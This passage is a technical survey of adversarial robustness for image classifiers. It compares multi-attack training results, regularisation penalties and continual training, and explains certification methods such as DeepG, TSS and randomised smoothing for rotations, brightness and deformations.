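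*MultiRobustBench* tested perceptual adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and found that the smaller networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, generally had better competitiveness ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The team suggests that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on, which would not affect networks trained without attacks.

More training data mostly improves average robustness rather than worst-case robustness. In Kang and colleagues' tests, pretraining on about a billion images raised a ResNeXt's score from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix, a data augmentation method, raised a ResNet-50's score more, from 13.2 to 23.2, without the extra images. On CIFAR-10, adding a million synthetic images to perceptual training raised the average competitiveness ratio to 69.1 but left the worst case about the same.

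Extra training data can also make a training method look better than it is. Kaufmann and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 score of 51.1% for a method that trains on several Lp norms, compared with 39.8% for L∞ training. The multi-norm network's accuracy on unaltered images, 88.9%, matches that of the *MultiRobustBench* entry that used extra data, so extra data may account for part of the gain.

The newest models in these comparisons date from 2023. The scores therefore don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would perform.

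### Penalising spread in the network's outputs

Variation regularisation, which *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* proposed, adds a penalty to adversarial training. For each image x, the penalty is the greatest distance between the network's outputs for any two allowed versions:

max over x′, x″ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

C(x) is the set of changes the developer knows about, and h gives the network's logits or internal features. Suppose two altered copies of a picture produce logits of (5, 1) and (3, 2). Both copies get the same prediction, but the penalty is √5 (about 2.2), so training still pushes their logits closer together.

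The theorem behind the method assumes that the unseen attack's set of possible changes contains the known attack's set, so the worst-case image for each attack lies in the larger set. If the loss changes at most M times as fast as the model's outputs, the two worst-case losses differ by at most M times the spread of the outputs over the larger set. Training reduces the spread only over the smaller set, so the bound is useful only if the two spreads are related. The assumption also excludes many important cases, since an L2 ball is not a subset of the images that stAdv can make.

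In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) prove a bound without that assumption. They measure how far each attack can move the logits from those of the unaltered image. The gap between the two losses is at most M times the sum of these distances, averaged over images, plus a term for sampling error. They use the distance for the known attack as their penalty.

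This bound is a reason to try the penalty, but it does not guarantee that the penalty will work, because training directly reduces only the known attack's distance and the unseen attack's distance could stay large. The bound can also be loose. For the usual cross-entropy loss, M is about 1.41, so if one attack moves the logits by 1 and the other by 3, the bound allows the losses to differ by up to 5.7. That is more than twice the loss of a network that gives ten classes equal probability.

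On ImageNet-100, variation regularisation raised the UA2 of perceptual adversarial training from 26.2% to 29.5%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

### One network under twelve attacks

The next table shows how differently the same network can score under different attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained networks on L∞ noise of 8/255 and tested them on twelve attacks, namely L∞, L2, stAdv, ReColorAdv and the eight from ImageNet-UA. The budgets were 0.5 for L2, 0.05 for stAdv, 0.06 for ReColorAdv and the medium level for the rest. (The caption names no dataset, but the paper's CIFAR-10 results include a nearly identical L2-trained network.)

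| Penalty | Unaltered | L∞ | stAdv | ReColorAdv | Elastic | Average of 12 | Union of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 51.0% | 6.3% | 56.3% | 51.0% | 48.7% | 1.3% |
| Variation | 82.6% | 51.5% | 19.0% | 62.1% | 52.0% | 50.5% | 5.1% |
| Distance from unaltered | 83.2% | 51.5% | 19.5% | 61.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% | 5.5% |
| Random uniform noise | 78.0% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 70.0% | 49.2% | 51.6% | 8.4% |

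The network without a penalty classified about half the images correctly on average across the twelve attacks, but only 1.3% correctly under every attack. Its accuracy was 51.0% under elastic deformation but 6.3% under stAdv, which also deforms images, so testing with only the elastic attack would have missed this weakness.

The network in the last row was trained with a penalty on changes in its logits under random noise. Its lowest accuracy under any single attack was 26.6%, but its union accuracy was 8.4% because different attacks fooled it on different images.

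StAdv and ReColorAdv ran for only 20 steps, so the accuracies under them are probably too high.

### Updating a deployed model

A developer can also wait for new attacks to appear and fine-tune the model on each one. In continual robust training, the developer accepts a higher error rate for a fixed period after an attack becomes known, then expects the updated model to resist every known attack.

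Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on L2 noise, then introduced stAdv, L∞ noise and ReColorAdv in turn, with ten epochs of fine-tuning after each. Fine-tuning on stAdv alone lowered accuracy under L2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.5%. When they applied their penalty during both the initial training and the fine-tuning, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

The table gives the results after the last update. "Sampled" means Croce and Hein's rule for picking one attack per batch. The times cover only the last update, except in the bottom row, which gives the full training time.

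| Method | Unaltered | Average of 4 | Union of 4 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 90.5% | 46.0% | 19.2% | 4.2 |
| Sampled | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| Sampled, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| Worst attack for each image | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 8.5 |
| Training from scratch on the worst | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

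Sampling with the penalty took 26.9 hours, including the initial training, and came within three points of the best union accuracy. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch worked better. The random-noise penalty helped in initial training but often reduced union accuracy in fine-tuning.

The biggest gain came before any update, when adding the penalty to L2 training with a weight of 1 raised accuracy under stAdv from 2.1% to 48.2%. This also doubled the training time. A separate experiment with a weight of 0.5 reached only 17.4%. A tester should rerun stAdv with more steps and several starting points before relying on the higher figure, because a penalty that flattens the logits may also weaken the gradients that the attack follows.

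Continual training also depends on the developer finding out about each new attack. Researchers publish their attacks, but criminals may not, and Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues leave detecting such attacks to future work. Until the developer detects an attack and finishes updating the model, the model has only the robustness it gained from earlier training.

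## Proving robustness to geometric and colour changes

Nearly all the robust accuracies so far were measured by running attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them, as AutoAttack did for DINOv2. A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives an image the same label after every change in a stated range. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that have such a proof, so no attack within the range can lower it.

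True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. If 30% of images have certificates and 38% survive the strongest attack, it is between 30% and 38%. A failed proof doesn't show that a harmful change exists, because the proof method may be too imprecise.

Robustness to small whole-pixel shifts is easy to prove, because shifting an image by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically produces only 49 images, and checking them all is a proof. A rotation angle can take infinitely many values, but it is a single number, so a tester can split its range into short intervals and prove robustness on each one. The work grows quickly with more parameters, since 20 intervals for each of four parameters make 160,000 combinations. Even one interval is difficult, because interpolation makes a pixel's value rise and fall unevenly as the image turns.

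### Bounding each pixel over a range of angles

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced DeepG, which encloses each pixel's value between two straight lines. They give the example of one pixel in a handwritten digit that turns by an angle φ between 0 and 45 degrees (0.79 radians). DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few random angles. Here it falls from 0.98 at 0.1 radians to 0.44 at 0.7. Then find the line that stays below all the samples and as close to them as possible, which is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
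2. Work out how far this line could rise above the true value between the samples. DeepG uses a limit on how fast the gap can change. If the line is 0.03 too high in the middle of an interval 0.02 radians wide, and the gap changes by at most 2 per radian, the line is at most 0.05 too high anywhere in that interval. DeepG splits intervals until the answer is precise enough. In the example, it is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
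3. Lower the line by the sum of the two, 0.10. The new line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the true value at every angle.

The same procedure gives the upper line. A verifier then carries the bounds through the network layer by layer until it has bounds on the class scores. If those bounds guarantee that the correct class scores highest, the verifier has proved the prediction correct for the whole interval.

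Lines work better than a fixed range for each pixel because they record how pixels change together. Suppose one pixel has the value 0.2 + φ and another 0.1 + φ, for φ from 0 to 0.5, so the first is always 0.1 brighter. A verifier that uses only their ranges, 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.1 to 0.6, must allow for any difference from −0.4 to 0.6. For MNIST digits shifted by up to 2 pixels each way, fixed ranges certified no images, while DeepG certified 77.0%.

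These percentages leave out images that the network misclassified before any change. DeepG certified 87.8% of the remaining CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, but the network's ordinary accuracy was 71.2%, so its certified accuracy was about 62.5%. The ranges were much smaller when changes were combined. For a combination of 1-degree rotations, 1% changes in size and contrast, and a brightness change of 0.001 (less than one brightness step in an image file), certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 40%.

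How a network is trained affects how many images a verifier can certify. For the 2-pixel shifts, Balunović and colleagues certified 12.0% of images for a network with ordinary training, 46.5% for one trained on random shifts, and 77.0% for one whose training also included PGD. Random shifts fooled the second network on only 4.0% of images, so many of its failed proofs were probably due to loose bounds.

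*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduced Semantify-NN, which puts extra layers in front of the classifier. These layers turn a parameter, such as an angle or a hue shift, into altered pixels, so an existing verifier can treat the parameter as the input. The verifier bounds each operation separately, including every sine and absolute value, so the errors accumulate, whereas DeepG bounds the whole transformation at once.

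### Faster proofs and camera movement

DeepG is slow, partly because it solves a separate optimisation problem for every pixel. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaces these problems with a formula that finds the best line through each sample and keeps the best of those lines. It also cuts the range into equal pieces from the start, so a graphics processor can check all the pieces at once. The table shows results for 100 test images, using intervals of 1 degree.

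| Dataset and rotation | Unaltered | Certified, both methods | DeepG, per image | Super-DeepG, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ±30° | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.4 s |
| CIFAR-10, ±10° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 1.9–7.6 s |

Part of the speed-up comes from hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, the new method also certified 18% of images as robust to rotations of up to 5 degrees, taking 3.7 seconds per image.

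*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each line in the bound with several straight pieces. With 6-degree intervals on MNIST, its method certified 91% of images, compared with 86% for Super-DeepG. But Super-DeepG reached 98% with 1-degree intervals, so using smaller intervals helped more than improving the bound.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, by Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), uses piecewise bounds to verify networks when a camera turns or moves in front of a flat object, such as a road sign. When the camera turns sideways, one side of the sign looks larger than the other, an effect that rotating or shifting the picture can't reproduce. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, they certified 61% of MNIST images when the camera rolled, which only rotates the picture, but 25% when it turned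 sideways and 5% when it tilted up or down. They certified no traffic signs under any of these rotations. For a network that judges whether a runway is visible, they certified 1% of images for 1-degree rotations and 16% for movements of 10 centimetres.

The low figures are not counts of errors, although Durand and colleagues interpret them as vulnerabilities. Their bounds also include images that no camera could produce, and the verifier timed out 178 times on the traffic signs. The proofs were also slow. On the team's laptop, it took an average of 31 minutes to compute the bounds for CIFAR-10 and 89 minutes to verify the traffic-sign network.

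### Certifying smooth deformations

A flow field has thousands of parameters, so splitting their ranges into small boxes is impractical. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (2020) bounds each pixel's value in terms of its own displacement, and limits both how far pixels move and how differently neighbouring pixels move. Flow attacks that cap displacement often lack the second limit.

Suppose the correct class leads by 0.2 + 0.4(v − w), where v and w are the horizontal displacements of two neighbouring pixels, each between −0.5 and 0.5. If the cap on distance is the only limit, v − w can be as low as −1, which gives a lead of −0.2. If the two displacements may also differ by at most 0.25, the lead is at least 0.1, so the classifier provably still predicts the correct class. In the paper's example, a proof that failed without this second limit succeeded when it was set to 0.25.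 Such a certificate covers only deformations that satisfy both limits, so an attack that obeys only the cap can still fool a certified network.

### Voting over random changes

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier instead of analysing its layers. The smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, changes each by a random amount, and returns the most common prediction. Engstrom and colleagues used a similar vote as a defence against rotations, but did not prove its robustness.

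Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended an existing proof for pixel noise to parameters such as brightness or angle. Suppose the random amounts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the top class has a probability of at least p_A and every other class at most p_B, the vote can't change for any parameter within

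R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 1.28σ. With σ = 0.2, the certificate covers every brightness shift of up to about 0.26 on the scale from 0 to 1.

This works for brightness because brightness changes add up. If an attacker brightens an image by 0.1 and the system then changes its brightness by a random amount, the total change is the random amount plus 0.1. The attacker has only shifted the centre of the distribution, which still overlaps the original. After a shift of σ, a class that had 90% of the votes keeps at least 61%, and it can't fall to 50% until the shift reaches 1.28σ.

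The argument assumes that nothing cuts off pixel values between the two changes. If the attacker brightens a pixel from 0.9 to 1.2 and an image file stores it as 1.0, darkening it by 0.3 gives 0.7 instead of 0.9. A tester should check whether the deployed system stores images this way.

### Why rotation needs an extra bound

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice doesn't give the same pixels as rotating it once by 30, because the software interpolates twice. Similarly, shifting the row (0, 1, 0) half a pixel to the right gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), and shifting it back gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which is blurrier than the original.

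Fischer and colleagues handle this with two layers of voting. The inner layer adds pixel noise, which makes its prediction robust within some L2 distance E. The outer layer adds random rotations. If the interpolation error is smaller than E, the inner prediction is the same as if rotations added up exactly.

Finding E is expensive. On ImageNet, the team replaced the search for the worst angle with ten random angles, so those certificates hold only against random attacks. This also applies to their headline result of 50% for 30-degree rotations on a ten-class version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, where the search covered the whole range, certified accuracy for 30 degrees was 25%, at about 350 seconds per image. (These are the corrected figures, since the conference version had a software error.)

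*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) certifies robustness to rotation without using random rotations. It rotates the original image to many closely spaced angles, uses pixel noise to certify an L2 ball around each result, and proves that the image at every angle in between falls inside one of the balls. On CIFAR-10, it used 556 angles and up to 10,000 noisy copies of each, so one image could need about 5.6 million predictions, although the method usually stops sooner. It also blacks out about 21% of a square image, the area outside a central circle.

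The table shows results for 500 images per dataset. The votes come from random samples, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The last two columns give accuracy under the strongest attacks the team tried.

| Change | Dataset | Certified | Same system, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | CIFAR-10 | 87.0% | 87.4% | 42.6% |
| Brightness ±40% | ImageNet | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
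| Rotation ±50° | MNIST | 97.4% | 98.2% | 11.0% |
| Rotation ±30° | CIFAR-10 | 63.6% | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| Rotation ±30° | ImageNet | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | CIFAR-10 | 61.4% | 68.2% | 9.0% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | ImageNet | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

For brightness, the certified and attacked accuracies almost match, so there is little uncertainty about the worst-case accuracy. For rotation on ImageNet, the certified system did only slightly better under attack than the ordinary network (37.8% against 37.0%), and when the attacker resized images by up to 30%, it did worse (36.4% against 49.8%). This may be because the certified system has to tolerate pixel noise. Choosing such a system gives a developer a proof of robustness, but not necessarily higher accuracy against the attacks available today.

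A deployed system also receives only the rotated image, whereas DeepG and TSS start from the original. Their certified accuracy therefore describes how the system should do on similar images, but doesn't certify each incoming one. Fischer and colleagues also tried to certify incoming images. For 91 of 100 MNIST digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 30 degrees, they certified that the prediction was correct and matched the one for the unseen original. The certificates rely on an error bound expected to hold for 99% of images.

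### Smoothing the movement of mass

Levine and Feizi's *Wasserstein Smoothing* describes a change to an image by the net flow of mass across each border between neighbouring pixels, so movements of mass can be added together too. Moving 0.1 of the mass two pixels to the right changes two of these flows by 0.1 each. The total, 0.2, is also the Wasserstein distance if movement is counted in horizontal and vertical steps.

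The system adds random noise to the flows and takes a vote. It uses Laplace noise, which suits a distance measured as the sum of absolute changes, so the formula for the radius differs from the one above. A certificate would need a radius of 1 to cover even a one-pixel shift of a whole digit.

### Certificates over a learned set of changes

None of the certificates above covers arbitrary recolouring. A proof of robustness to brightness changes or a single hue shift does not cover attacks that can change colours far more freely, such as ReColorAdv and cAdv. Texture transfer has no short list of parameters to bound, and an image from a generative model may have no original to start from.

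In *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) train a generator on pairs of images, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. The generator takes an original x and a short code z and produces an altered image g(x, z). The allowed images are those it makes from codes within a distance ε of zero. Codes can be added exactly, so the smoothing formula applies to z with no interpolation error. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) also adds Gaussian noise to a generator's codes, to certify both ordinary classifiers and networks that first predict named concepts, such as the colour of a wing, and then the class.

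The proof covers only the generator's images, which may not include the changes a tester cares about. For example, if the generator can't reproduce hard shadows, the certificate doesn't cover real photographs that contain them. The certificate also guarantees a wrong answer for any image within the radius that has changed class, as it did for the MNIST digits that people relabelled. The radius itself has no fixed meaning, because rescaling the codes changes it without changing any image.

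The first assumption is that codes within ε can reproduce real changes. A tester can check this on real pairs kept out of training, by finding the code within ε whose image is closest to each altered photograph and measuring the remaining difference. The second assumption is that images made from these codes keep their class. To check it, people should label images made from codes near the limit, including codes chosen to make another classifier fail, because random codes may miss the few that change the class.
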